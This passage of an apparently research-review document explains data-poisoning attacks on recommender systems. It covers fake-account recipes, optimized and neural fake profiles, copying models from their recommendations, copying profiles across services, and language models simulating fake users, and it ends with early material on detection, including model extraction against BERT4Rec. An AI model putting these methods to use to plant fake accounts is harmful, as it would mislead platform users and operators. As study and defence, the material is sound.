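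On a matrix factorization model, HR@20 for any of the five target items was 0.0614 before the attack. It rose to 0.0620 with the random attack and 0.0630 with the popular one. Across 6,014 users, that is about four and ten more people with a target item in their top 20. The reported variation between runs was 0.004 to 0.007, several times larger than either change. Some of that variation comes from the target items, which were redrawn for each of the ten runs, rather than from the attack. Even so, the figures are not good evidence that either recipe worked.

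The two experiments differ in almost everything except the films and the share of fake accounts, so comparing them doesn't show that recommenders have become harder to fool since 2004.

| | Lam and Riedl | Xie and colleagues, MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7,463 | 6,014 |
| Films | 3,404 | 3,232 |
| Fake accounts | Up to 100 (1.3%) | About 60 (1%) |
| Films per fake account | 3,404 | 38 |
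| Fake entries relative to real ones | 34% | 1% |
| Feedback | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Positive interactions only |
| Victim model | Nearest neighbour | Matrix factorization |

Profile length is a more likely cause of the weaker result on MovieLens-1M than dataset size, since MovieLens-1M has only slightly fewer users and films than the 2004 data. A fake account with 38 random films shares, on average, only 0.45 films with a real user who has 38. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, every fake account shared all of a user's films.

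Fixed-recipe attacks are weaker when the catalogue is large. On the Amazon-book data, with 91,599 items and 57 interactions per account, a random profile shares an average of 0.035 items with a typical user, so most fake accounts have nothing in common with most real ones. Adding best-sellers increases the overlap, but buying a best-seller reveals little about a person's taste. A larger service also has more real users who closely resemble any given person, and more items competing for the same 20 recommendation slots.

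Implicit feedback removes most of the differences between the recipes. The random and average attacks differ only in the ratings they give to fillers, so if an account can only click, both become the same list of random items plus the target. The love/hate attack is no longer possible, since users can't record dislike with a click, and a segment attack can no longer push the target away from other items by rating them 1. Burke and colleagues noted in 2005 that an attacker would need software that visits the site and behaves in a planned way, because they can't simply assign ratings to web pages.

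The recipes work in some cases. On Gowalla, the popular attack raised HR@20 on LightGCN from 0.0099 to 0.0132, an increase of a third and well outside the reported variation. Xie and colleagues attribute the generally weak results to the attacker picking items by hand so that they occur together with the target, without directly optimizing how many people will see the target.

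## Fake accounts computed by optimization

An attacker using a fixed recipe has to guess which filler items will help. An attacker who has much of the training data can instead compute a fake profile by estimating how training on it would change a recommender. This is the two-level optimization problem from the discussion of timing, in which the outer level chooses the fake data and the inner level trains the recommender. An attacker without access to the victim model solves it on a surrogate model.

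An attacker cannot feasibly find the best set of fake profiles by trying every possibility. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) gives the attacker 131 fake accounts on the Gowalla dataset, which has about 14,000 venues. That makes about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices, one for each pairing of account and venue, and testing each combination of choices would require its own training run. Researchers therefore start with some set of fake profiles and improve it step by step.

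### One round of the calculation

The hit rate is a poor guide for small improvements because it changes only when the target item enters or leaves someone's top K. Tang and colleagues use a smoother measure of the attacker's success:

loss = −Σ log [exp(target item's score) / Σ exp(each item's score)]

The outer sum runs over all real users and the inner one over all items. Suppose that, for one user, the target item scores 1 and the only two other items score 2 and 3. The fraction is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. If the fake data raises the target's score to 2.5, the fraction becomes 0.31 and the loss falls to 1.18. The item has moved only from third place to second, so HR@1 is still 0, but the attacker can see from the lower loss that the change helped.

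Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate model on the real data plus the current fake profiles.
2. For every account and item, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that entry in the fake data rose slightly.
3. The attacker moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. The entries are now fractions, but an account can't click on 0.3 of an item. The attacker turns them back into a permitted profile, a step called projection.

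The invented example below follows one fake account through steps 2 to 4. The step size is 1, and the projection changes each value to 1 if it is at least 0.2 and to 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues use the same threshold on their artificial data.

| Item | Before | Gradient of the loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
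| C | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The account drops item A and adds item B. A click on item C would also have helped slightly, but the projection discards that information. Tang and colleagues ran 50 such rounds on their artificial data, with 100 training updates in each.

### Getting the gradient

Step 2 is the hard part, because the fake data affects the ranking mainly through training. The gradient has two terms:

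total effect = direct effect with the model's parameters fixed + effect through the trained parameters

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked out a gradient for matrix factorization. They assume a white-box attacker, following the security principle that a system should be safe even if its design is public. They use the fact that, once training has finished, a small change to any user or item vector no longer reduces the training error. This gives an equation for each vector, and differentiating the equation for an item's vector shows how one fake rating of that item moves it:

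change in the item's vector per unit of rating = (λI + Σ uuᵀ)⁻¹ × the fake account's vector

Here the sum runs over the vectors u of everyone who rated the item, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the vectors small. If each user and item has a single number instead of a vector, and λ and every user's number are 1, the change is 1/(1 + n) for an item with n ratings. The number for an item with nine ratings moves by 0.1 per unit change in a rating, and the number for an item with 999 ratings moves by 0.001. Fake ratings therefore have the most effect on items that few people have rated.

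Li and colleagues also let the attacker combine goals, such as promoting an item while keeping all other predictions close to their original values, which they call leaving a "light trace". Another variant imitates real users by keeping the fake ratings close to each item's usual ratings. The simplest version of the attack picks each account's items at random, and a statistical test on MovieLens data distinguished those choices from real users' choices. The same test found no clear difference for the imitating profiles, which were slightly less effective, but this one result is weak evidence that an operator would miss them.

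Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, extended the approach to recommenders that rank items by random walk. The walk starts at a user in a network of users and items, follows links at random, and returns to that user with a fixed probability at each step. The system recommends the items where the walk spends the most time. Fang and colleagues replace the hit rate with an approximation based on the probability that the walk visits each item, treat the fake ratings as continuous numbers, and convert the solution back into whole-number ratings of a limited number of items.

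They report that fake accounts equal to 1% of users could put an unpopular item in about 580 times as many top-10 lists. The multiple is large because almost nobody saw the item before the attack. In a comparison on an unpopular item, their attack had a hit rate of 0.4% and an earlier attack had 0.0%, a difference of four users in a thousand.

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) returned to matrix factorization, this time to change recommendation lists. An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. It uses the shape of the training error around the trained model to make this estimate without retraining the model for each example. The attack uses these estimates to find the real users who most influence whether a target item is recommended.

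Tang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks computed the wrong gradient because they "completely ignored" the fake data's effect through the trained parameters. In most models that use vectors, this is the only effect, because the model computes a real user's score for an item from the user's vector and the item's vector, and the fake data doesn't appear in that formula.

The criticism is too strong for Li and colleagues, whose 2016 gradient formula does include the change in the item's vector. However, the formula holds real users' vectors fixed. Once fake ratings have moved an item's vector, further training also adjusts the vectors of the real users who rated that item.

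Tang and colleagues instead treat training as a long series of small updates and differentiate through every one. For example, a model might have one parameter that starts at 0, with each update moving it a fifth of the remaining distance towards a fake value x. After ten updates, the parameter is 0.89x, so the correct gradient with respect to x is 0.89. Differentiating through only the last three updates gives 0.49, and differentiating through none of them gives 0.

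The exact method needs a lot of memory because the attacker must store the model's parameters after every update. Tracking only the last few updates saves memory and time. Tang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items. The attacker planned and tested the attack on the same kind of model, WRMF, a form of matrix factorization for clicks that gives more weight to recorded interactions than to empty cells. Tracking all 100 updates gave the target item an HR@10 of 0.568, and tracking the last five gave 0.368. The attack barely changed how well the model predicted real users' own choices, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed it.

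These hit rates come from a setting that is very generous to the attacker. There are 11% as many fake accounts as real users, and a random ordering would already put any given item in the top ten 3.3% of the time. With a neural-network surrogate, tracking only some of the updates worked better than tracking all of them to get the exact gradient. Tang and colleagues suspect that a slightly noisy gradient helps the search escape poor solutions.

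### Profiles written by a neural network

*Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) distinguishes gradient attacks from neural attacks, in which a generative network produces the fake profiles. AUSH (Augmented Shilling Attack), from *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, is a neural attack. It doesn't solve the two-level problem and is trained without a recommender.

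AUSH starts with a real user's profile and keeps a sample of that person's ratings as filler items. A network called the generator then supplies ratings for a few selected items, and the target item gets the highest rating. Three training goals shape the generator:

- **Reconstruction:** its ratings should match what the real user gave the selected items.
- **Promotion:** its ratings of the selected items should be high, so that the fake account resembles people who like those items.
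- **Disguise:** a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell fake profiles from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.

The network generates only a small part of each profile. On MovieLens-100K, 90 of the 94 ratings in a profile come from a real user and only three from the generator. The attacker therefore needs individual people's ratings, the kind of access that Mobasher and colleagues considered least practical.

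The researchers added 50 fake profiles to a dataset of 943 users, an increase of about 5%. The table shows the share of users who had a target item in their top ten after the attack. The long-tail targets had at most one rating. NMF and NNMF are both forms of matrix factorization, and NNMF uses a neural network. The autoencoders compress a user's or an item's ratings and then reconstruct them to predict the missing ones.

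| Victim model | Targets | AUSH | Best fixed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | Random | 18.5% | 17.9% (average) |
| NMF | Long-tail | 50.6% | 52.8% (random) |
| NNMF | Random | 17.0% | 11.1% (average) |
| NNMF | Long-tail | 34.2% | 22.6% (random) |
| User autoencoder | Random | 20.1% | 2.3% (average) |
| User autoencoder | Long-tail | 48.9% | 54.2% (segment) |
| Item autoencoder | Random | 9.9% | 10.3% (average) |
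| Item autoencoder | Long-tail | 23.7% | 11.0% (average) |

A fixed recipe beats AUSH in three of the eight rows and almost matches it in a fourth. But the best recipe varies, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim model can't tell which to choose. AUSH gives more consistent results on this dataset, but on Amazon's car accessories data the segment attack often does much better.

The discriminator mainly helps disguise the fake accounts and doesn't seem to make the promotion stronger. Against the item autoencoder, averaged over both kinds of target, AUSH reached 16.8% of users with the discriminator and 18.5% without it. Two general-purpose generators of the same type, without AUSH's other training goals, barely promoted the targets.

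### IndirectAD: promoting an easier item alongside the target

With very few fake accounts, even optimized profiles may fail to promote an item that has little in common with what the intended viewers like. IndirectAD, from Mao and colleagues, therefore solves the two-level optimization problem jointly for the target and a trigger item that is easier to promote. A collaborative model treats items with the same users as related, so promoting the trigger can also promote the target. The bandwagon attack also links the target to more appealing items, but IndirectAD calculates which item to use.

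To find the trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimization for each candidate item and chooses the one whose loss falls most. The fake profiles start with random items plus the trigger and the target. The attacker then optimizes the profiles with an equal mix of two losses, one for the trigger and one for the target. Searching all 20,679 items in the Amazon Books data for a trigger took about 3.4 hours. Limiting the search to the 500 most popular items took eight minutes and lowered HR@20 only from 0.36% to 0.34%.

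Mao and colleagues planned the attack on WRMF and tested it on WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. They used data on books and art supplies from Amazon, games from Steam and films from MovieLens-1M. The attacker sees half of the users and can add fake accounts equal to a small percentage of that half. The table compares the attack with the gradient method of Tang and colleagues, using HR@20 on WRMF among the users the attacker wants to reach.

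| Dataset | Budget | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Arts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam | 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| Books | 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Arts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
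| MovieLens-1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

These are meaningful gains for the number of fake accounts, but they involve few people. All the Books percentages are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of about 1,050 users. If so, ten fake accounts got the book into 12 people's lists, and five got it into four people's lists.

Users in the Books group have similar histories, which suits the attack because one trigger can appeal to most of them. When Mao and colleagues instead formed the group from a random third of all users, HR@20 with ten fake accounts fell from 1.14% to 0.40%.

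IndirectAD's advantage over the older attack is also less certain than it appears from the table. In a later test, Mao and colleagues again attacked WRMF on Books with randomly selected target users. The older attack reached 0.31% with ten accounts and 0.15% with five, although it had scored zero with both in the earlier comparison. IndirectAD reached 0.74% with ten accounts and 0.19% with five. With five accounts, the difference between the attacks is smaller than the reported variation in IndirectAD's result. Mao and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of results differ.

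Mao and colleagues built a simple detector to measure how visible the repeated pairing is. It scores each account by how often its items occur together in the whole dataset. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a fake account above a real one, was 0.72 against IndirectAD with ten accounts and 0.60 against the older attack. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack also became less effective, with HR@20 falling from 0.74% to 0.40%.

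An existing detector had an AUC of at most 0.22, which Mao and colleagues call extremely low. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks real accounts as more suspicious than fake ones. An operator who noticed this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78, so the result isn't good evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

### Popular and unpopular targets

Mao and colleagues also varied the popularity of the target book. The table shows HR@20 for randomly selected target users, without an attack and with ten fake accounts.

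| Target's popularity | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.67% → 0.97% | 0.54% → 0.93% | 0.27% → 0.43% |
| Next 20% | 0% → 0.40% | 0% → 0.28% | 0.03% → 0.50% |
| Next 25% | 0% → 0.09% | 0% → 0.10% | 0.01% → 0.08% |
| Bottom 50% | 0% → 0.15% | 0% → 0.11% | 0.02% → 0.07% |

Books in the top quarter by popularity gain between 0.17 and 0.47 percentage points. Those in the lower three quarters gain at most 0.15, although many start at zero, so their relative gain is infinite. For an unpopular book, the attack therefore does about as well as a random ordering of the catalogue, which would put any given book in the top 20 for about 0.10% of users.

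In the test of different trigger searches, which used books from the second group, the target book still ranked about 20,340th out of 20,679 on average after the attack. A few users saw it in their top 20, but for the typical user it stayed near the bottom of the catalogue.

AUSH produced the opposite pattern, with much higher hit rates for films that had at most one rating. Lam and Riedl also found unpopular films easiest to promote. The kind of feedback probably explains much of the difference. A system that predicts star ratings can put a film with one real rating and 50 fake top ratings first in someone's list. In a system that learns from clicks, an item with few clicks starts far down the ranking, and ten more clicks may move its vector a long way without bringing it near the top 20. AUSH also had a much larger budget, at about 5% of users, compared with less than 0.1% for IndirectAD.

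### Attacks with a single account

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes SUI-Attack for attacks with one fake account, the smallest possible budget. SUI-Attack treats the account as a new point in the network of users and items and generates its connections from information in the rest of the network. The paper reports promising results with one account and results comparable to those of existing attacks with several accounts. It leaves explaining why one account is enough to future work.

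The smallest budget that Mao and colleagues test on MovieLens-1M is also a single account. It raised HR@20 from 5.82% to 6.20% on WRMF, from 5.57% to 5.99% on ItemAE and from 7.04% to 7.25% on Mult-VAE. These gains are too small to separate from ordinary variation, because HR@20 without any attack differs by similar or larger amounts between the paper's two sets of runs (5.36% and 5.82% on WRMF, 6.41% and 7.04% on Mult-VAE).

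## Attacking a recommender whose model and data are hidden

The optimized attacks compute fake profiles from real interactions. Even IndirectAD, which assumes less than most, lets its attacker see the interactions of half the users. An attacker without such data needs a substitute, and researchers have tried several, ranging from the victim model's recommendations to film ratings from another website. Most of these require some other kind of access, which can be just as hard to get.

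### Learning from the victim model's responses

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earned more. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this to fake profiles. Its program chooses which items the fake accounts will click, injects the profiles and receives a reward based on the resulting recommendations. If profiles with a certain filler item put the target item into 30 observed lists and profiles without it put the target into 10, the program will choose that filler more often. The program doesn't need the recommender's gradients or a copy of its model. PoisonRec handles large catalogues with a binary tree, so choosing one of 100,000 items takes about 17 left-or-right decisions.

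Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) object in *Reverse Attack* that the attacker has to know how often the service recommended certain items over a period, and in practice rarely does. Delay is probably a bigger obstacle, since the attacker usually gets each reward only after the operator retrains the model.

Such a program can need a very large number of trials. In a later attack, *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025) trained theirs for 1.5 million steps across 15 simulated recommenders. At one step per retraining, this would take about 4,100 years on a live service that retrained daily. They also reset each simulation every 4,000 steps to remove the fake profiles. On a live service, profiles from failed trials stay in the data unless the attacker can delete them, and they may expose the attack. *Towards Robust Recommendation*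 (2024), a review of attacks and defences, lists low data efficiency and unstable learning among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning for such attacks.

LOKI, the attack in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), avoids the wait by training against a simulator. It uses influence functions to estimate the effect of injected profiles, so even the simulator doesn't have to be retrained. But the simulator needs data, and *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) points out that LOKI assumes access to the complete interaction data, which this attacker lacks.

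### Copying the model from its recommendations

Yue and colleagues obtain a surrogate model without any real data. Their method, model extraction, trains a copy of the victim model on its answers to the attacker's queries. It exploits the fact that a sequential recommender predicts the next item from the previous ones, so the attacker can use it to write plausible histories:

1. The attacker submits a history with one random item and receives the victim model's top 100 recommendations.
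2. The attacker picks an item from that list, adds it to the history and asks again, until the history has 200 items (on MovieLens-1M) or 50 (on the Steam and Amazon Beauty data).
3. After collecting 5,000 histories, the attacker trains the surrogate to reproduce the lists.

The lists show the order of items but not their scores, so the surrogate's training loss penalizes items ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the victim ranks item A directly above item B, but the surrogate scores A at 2.0 and B at 2.5. With a required margin of 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 1, and it falls to zero once A scores at least 0.5 more than B. A second term penalizes the surrogate if randomly drawn items score too close to the listed ones.

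Yue and colleagues tested the method on three sequential models: SASRec, BERT4Rec and NARM. On average, the surrogate's top ten shared 5.7 items with the victim model's, compared with 4.5 when the histories consisted of random items. The best copy, of NARM on MovieLens-1M, shared 7.5 items, and the worst, of BERT4Rec on Beauty, shared 2.9. In these tests the attacker knew the victim model's architecture, but the researchers also tried surrogates with a different architecture from the victim's.

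The budget of 5,000 counts histories, and the attacker collects a recommendation list after every item in each history. That makes about a million lists on MovieLens-1M and 250,000 on each of the other datasets. The method also assumes an interface that accepts any history the attacker makes up. On an ordinary website, the attacker would have to click on each item to add it to an account's history. Without a way to clear histories, the attacker would need 5,000 accounts and about a million clicks to copy a recommender trained on MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 real users and about a million real interactions.

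Researchers still make this assumption. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks generative recommenders, which produce the code of a recommended item instead of scoring every item. It assumes the attacker can submit arbitrary histories and view the full catalogue, and calls this a realistic black-box setting.

Yue and colleagues used the surrogate to generate fake profiles that alternate between target items and items the surrogate scores as unlikely to go with them. These profiles are meant to teach the victim model that a target can follow almost any item. They added fake accounts equal to 1% of users (60 on MovieLens-1M, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty) and retrained the victim model once. The table shows NDCG@10 for the target items on SASRec, before and after the attack.

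| Target's popularity | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 0.217 → 0.351 | 0.327 → 0.352 | 0.246 → 0.477 |
| Middle 60% | 0.034 → 0.067 | 0.012 → 0.021 | 0.030 → 0.309 |
| Bottom 20% | 0.008 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.009 → 0.235 |

These scores come from ranking each item against 100 randomly drawn ones, where a random order would give 0.045. Unpopular items on MovieLens-1M and Steam therefore remained below chance after the attack. The gains on Beauty are probably large because there is so little data. The average product has fewer than seven interactions, so 402 accounts that keep returning to the targets can easily outweigh the real users.

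Yue and colleagues also appended items to the histories of real users, an attack known as profile pollution. It needs no retraining and works much better. With ten added items, SASRec's NDCG@10 for popular targets on MovieLens-1M rose from 0.217 to 0.981. But the attacker has to control other people's accounts, for example through malware, and each addition affects only one person.

A more faithful copy of the victim model helps profile pollution more than it helps fake-account attacks. In profile pollution against NARM on Beauty, attacks planned on the surrogate had 55.6% of the effect of attacks planned on the victim model itself. For fake accounts, the surrogate and the victim model gave comparable results, and Yue and colleagues suspect that the method of generating profiles limits the attack.

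In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the surrogate a better copy of the victim model by using ranking positions. They give position j the value 0.97^(j − 1) and convert these values into a probability distribution that the surrogate has to match. In a list of 100, the first item gets about 6.7 times the probability of the last, so errors near the top count more. They justify the curve on the grounds that people pay less attention to items further down a list. Because the curve is the same for every list, it contains no information about the victim model's actual scores.

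Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average overlap rose from 5.7 to 6.3 items out of ten. In seven of the nine, the gain over the better of two earlier methods was under 0.3 items. Zhang, Li and colleagues then used the copy for profile pollution, and their hit rate on MovieLens-1M was about 2.4% above that of the strongest alternative. This step chooses its items partly by how often they occur with the target in "historical logs", so the complete attack uses interaction data even though the extraction doesn't.

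The paper illustrates the new method's stealth with one user's history. The older method inserted the film *Montana* three times, which looks suspicious. But the new method's sequence of 11 films contains three films twice each, so a simple check for repeats would flag it too.

### Copying people from another service

Films and products often appear on several services, some of which have public data. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes CopyAttack, which exploits this by copying real user profiles from a source service into fake accounts on the target service. The attacker needs the source profiles, a source catalogue that overlaps with the target's, and accounts with which to observe the results.

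CopyAttack selects only from the profiles of people who interacted with the target item on the source service. It groups similar profiles in a tree, and a reinforcement learning program moves down the tree to select one. A second program sets how much of the profile to keep, from 10% to 100%, centred on the target item. If a profile contains ten films and the target is the fifth, keeping 50% leaves films three to seven. After every three injections, the attacker checks what share of 50 observer accounts have the target in their recommendations and uses it as the reward.

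Fan and colleagues copied 30 profiles from Flixster to attack a recommender trained on MovieLens-10M, and 30 from Netflix to attack one trained on MovieLens-20M. Each target item had fewer than ten interactions. The table shows the average HR@20.

| Attack | Flixster to MovieLens-10M | Netflix to MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Random profiles | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Random profiles that contain the target, shortened | 17.7% | 10.2% |
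| CopyAttack | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The third row shows the better of two shortened versions. On the Flixster data, choosing people who had rated the target and trimming their profiles achieved more than half of the total gain, without any feedback from the victim model.

The percentages are less impressive than they look. Fan and colleagues describe ranking each item against 100 sampled items. If they also did this in the attack tests, as the high starting values suggest, a random order would give an HR@20 of 19.8%. CopyAttack would then have moved obscure films from far below chance to slightly above it. Ranked against the full catalogue of about 7,000 films, those films would still rarely appear in anyone's top 20.

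The fake accounts were also unusually active. The profiles that CopyAttack injected into the Flixster data had 695 items on average, while a real user in the MovieLens-10M data had about 23. This is probably because people who rate obscure films tend to rate many others. The thirty accounts made up 0.16% of users but increased the number of interactions by nearly 5%. Although each profile came from a real person, a filter based on profile length alone would probably have caught most of them.

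CopyAttack avoids the retraining problem by targeting PinSage, a graph model that computes an item's vector from its neighbours in the network. Fan and colleagues kept PinSage's parameters fixed, so injected interactions could change its recommendations immediately. If a service updated its item vectors once a day, the attacker would need ten days to get the ten rounds of feedback for one set of 30 profiles, and the attack program normally needs many such sets to learn.

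The feedback is also coarse, because with 50 observer accounts the reward can only change in steps of two percentage points. If an attack raises the target's true hit rate from 0 to 0.5%, there is a 78% chance that none of the 50 accounts will see the item, which would leave the reward at zero even though the attack had some effect.

*Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the attack with CopyAttack+, which trains a surrogate model on the source service to get additional feedback without querying the victim model.

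Agate, Lo Re and colleagues rely on a surrogate even more. Their program learns its strategy on a simple matrix factorization model trained on the source data, and it can add, remove or change ratings in the copied profiles. In tests with MovieLens and Netflix ratings, fake profiles equal to 3% of users gave the targets an HR@10 of about 0.25 on NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorization with a neural network, compared with 0.095 when the targets were linked to popular items. The researchers describe the profiles as stealthy but leave systematic testing against detectors to future work.

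The same group extended the approach to sequential recommenders in *Black-Box Poisoning Attacks on Sequential Recommender Systems via Cross-Domain Profiles* (Agate, Barreca and colleagues, 2026). They copy users from MovieLens-100K into a sample of the Netflix data. A neural network summarizes each user's history, giving more weight to recent actions, and a reinforcement learning program selects profiles using only a surrogate model. They report a relative improvement in hit rate of up to 60%. A relative figure doesn't show how many people see the item, since a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% and a rise from 25% to 40% are both improvements of 60%.

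All of these experiments depend on overlapping catalogues. In Fan and colleagues' data, the source service had 83% of the MovieLens-10M films and 62% of the MovieLens-20M films, and every target item had to be one of these shared films. Agate, Lo Re and colleagues removed all unshared items from the victim's catalogue. This requirement suits films, which many services share, but not a seller's own product or a creator's new video, which may exist on only one platform and so have no users elsewhere to copy.

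### Working from public pages

Reverse Attack, from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, works without the training data or another service. Many shops display similar items next to each product. The attacker opens a random product page, records the recommended items, clicks one and repeats this many times. On sites that show only personal recommendations, the attacker opens accounts, rates random items and records what the site suggests.

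The surrogate represents each item as a point and places items close together if the site recommends them together. The attacker then calculates how the points would have to move for ten target items to become neighbours of as many other items as possible. The attacker uses the difference to work out which pairs of items need to occur together more often in people's histories, and writes fake profiles that contain those pairs. On sites that record clicks or purchases, each profile has 50 actions, made up of ten pairs and 30 popular filler items.

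Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected recommendations from live websites and compared them with the surrogate's. The top-ten lists overlapped by 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 80% for Amazon books and 74% for Amazon as a whole. The test items came from the collected data, so some of this overlap may reflect the surrogate's memorization of those pages. The Amazon sample contained 50,000 products, about 0.014% of the catalogue, and a seller whose product isn't in the sample can't use the surrogate to plan an attack for it.

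For ethical reasons, the attack itself was tested only on public datasets. The table shows results for a matrix factorization model on Amazon's digital music data. "Hit rate" here means the share of top-ten places that the ten target items occupy. The last column shows the better of two white-box attacks by Li and colleagues (2016).

| Fake accounts | Bandwagon | Reverse Attack | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
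| 0.1% of users | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 35.9% | 47.8% |

At a budget of 1%, the attacker without inside knowledge achieved a little over half the effect of the fully informed attacker and more than three times that of the bandwagon attack. *Reverse Attack* states in its introduction that its method outperforms white-box competitors, but its matrix factorization results mostly show the opposite.

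These budgets don't count the accounts needed to collect the data. For each public dataset, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues gathered 100,000 sets of recommendations by the method that uses accounts. They describe each set as coming from one account, which would mean 100,000 accounts to study MovieLens-100K, a dataset with 943 users, before an attack that uses 48 accounts at the 5% budget. An attacker could reuse accounts, but the earlier ratings would then influence the later recommendations. If a shop displays similar items publicly, an attacker can collect the data without these accounts.

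On the live sites, they sent at most four requests a minute, which they describe as far below the servers' limits. The table applies the same rate to the other methods, counting one request per list.

| Method | Lists needed | Time at four a minute |
|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack, one set of 30 profiles | 500 | 2 hours |
| Reverse Attack, one dataset | At least 100,000 | 17 days |
| Model extraction, Steam or Beauty | 250,000 | 43 days |
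| Model extraction, MovieLens-1M | 1,000,000 | 174 days |

An attacker with 100 accounts could reduce the longest of these to less than two days. The number of requests is therefore less of a barrier than their content. Although anyone can open a product page, few services will return the top 100 recommendations for an invented history.

### Fake users simulated by language models

An attacker can use a large language model's some general knowledge of what people watch, read and buy in place of the hidden interaction data. The attacker gives the model a description of a person and a list of items, and asks which items that person would choose, how they would rate them and what they would write in a review. The 2025 work on low-knowledge shilling with simulated users takes this approach, and *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites two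 other 2026 papers that use language-model agents for shilling.

This method needs no output from the victim model. With the MovieLens-1M budget of 60 accounts and 38 interactions per account, the attacker needs at most 2,280 decisions from the language model, which cost little. Registering the accounts and keeping them active costs as much as before.

A language model can probably write a fake profile in which a horror fan chooses other horror films, which could improve on the random fillers of the older recipes. But it has no direct information about which users of a particular service are close to seeing the target item, or which fillers would move the target's vector most. A convincing profile also doesn't necessarily promote the item better. In the AUSH experiments, training the generator to imitate real users slightly reduced the promotion effect against one of the victim models. The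 language model also has the least information about the newest items, which have the fewest real interactions to offset the fake ones.

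## Detecting fake accounts and bounding their influence

Most of the attacks described so far targeted recommenders that treat every account as genuine. An operator who expects fake accounts can remove them before training, train the model in a way that reduces their influence, or choose a method with a proven limit on that influence. These defences all deal with interactions, so edited pictures and descriptions require different ones.

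### Features that give fake accounts away

A detector usually starts by turning each account's history into a few numbers, called features. One long-established feature measures how far an account's ratings lie from each item's mean, and gives more weight to items that few people have rated. For each item, it takes

|account's rating − item's mean rating| / number of ratings the item has

and averages the result over all the items the account rated. Suppose an account gives a 5 to an obscure film with a mean of 2 and ten ratings. That film contributes 3/10 = 0.3. A rating of 4 for a film with a mean of 3.8 and 500 ratings contributes only 0.0004. Obscure target items therefore stand out most, but filler items dilute the signal. With nine fillers like the second film, the average is 0.03, and with 99 it is 0.003.

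The filler ratings can also be unusual in themselves. In the random attack, they are further from the items' mean ratings than most people's ratings are. In the average attack, they are closer, because the attack copies those means and real people's ratings vary more around them.

Another feature is the account's average similarity to its closest neighbours. An account built to agree with almost everyone has an unusual pattern of similarities, and accounts built the same way often resemble each other.

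Some signs appear only when the operator compares accounts. Sixty accounts may each have a plausible history but look suspicious together if they all give top ratings to the same little-known film in the same week. However, a new release with enthusiastic fans can produce the same pattern.

### Learning to recognize fake accounts

Supervised detectors learn from accounts labelled as real or fake. Wang, Ye and colleagues list CoDetector, DegreeSAD and BayesDetector as examples. Labelled fakes are scarce because attackers add few accounts, and semi-supervised detectors are designed to work with a small number of them. Unsupervised detectors need no labels. They look for statistical outliers or use a method such as k-means, which groups accounts with similar features, so that a small, tight group stands out.

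Even an accurate detector can remove many real users. Suppose one catches 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. On MovieLens-1M with a 1% budget, it would catch 57 of the 60 fakes and also flag about 60 real people. With a 0.05% budget, it would catch most or all of the three fakes and still flag about 60 real people. On a service with 100 million real users, it would wrongly flag a million. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) states more generally that methods which filter data inevitably exclude some normal samples.

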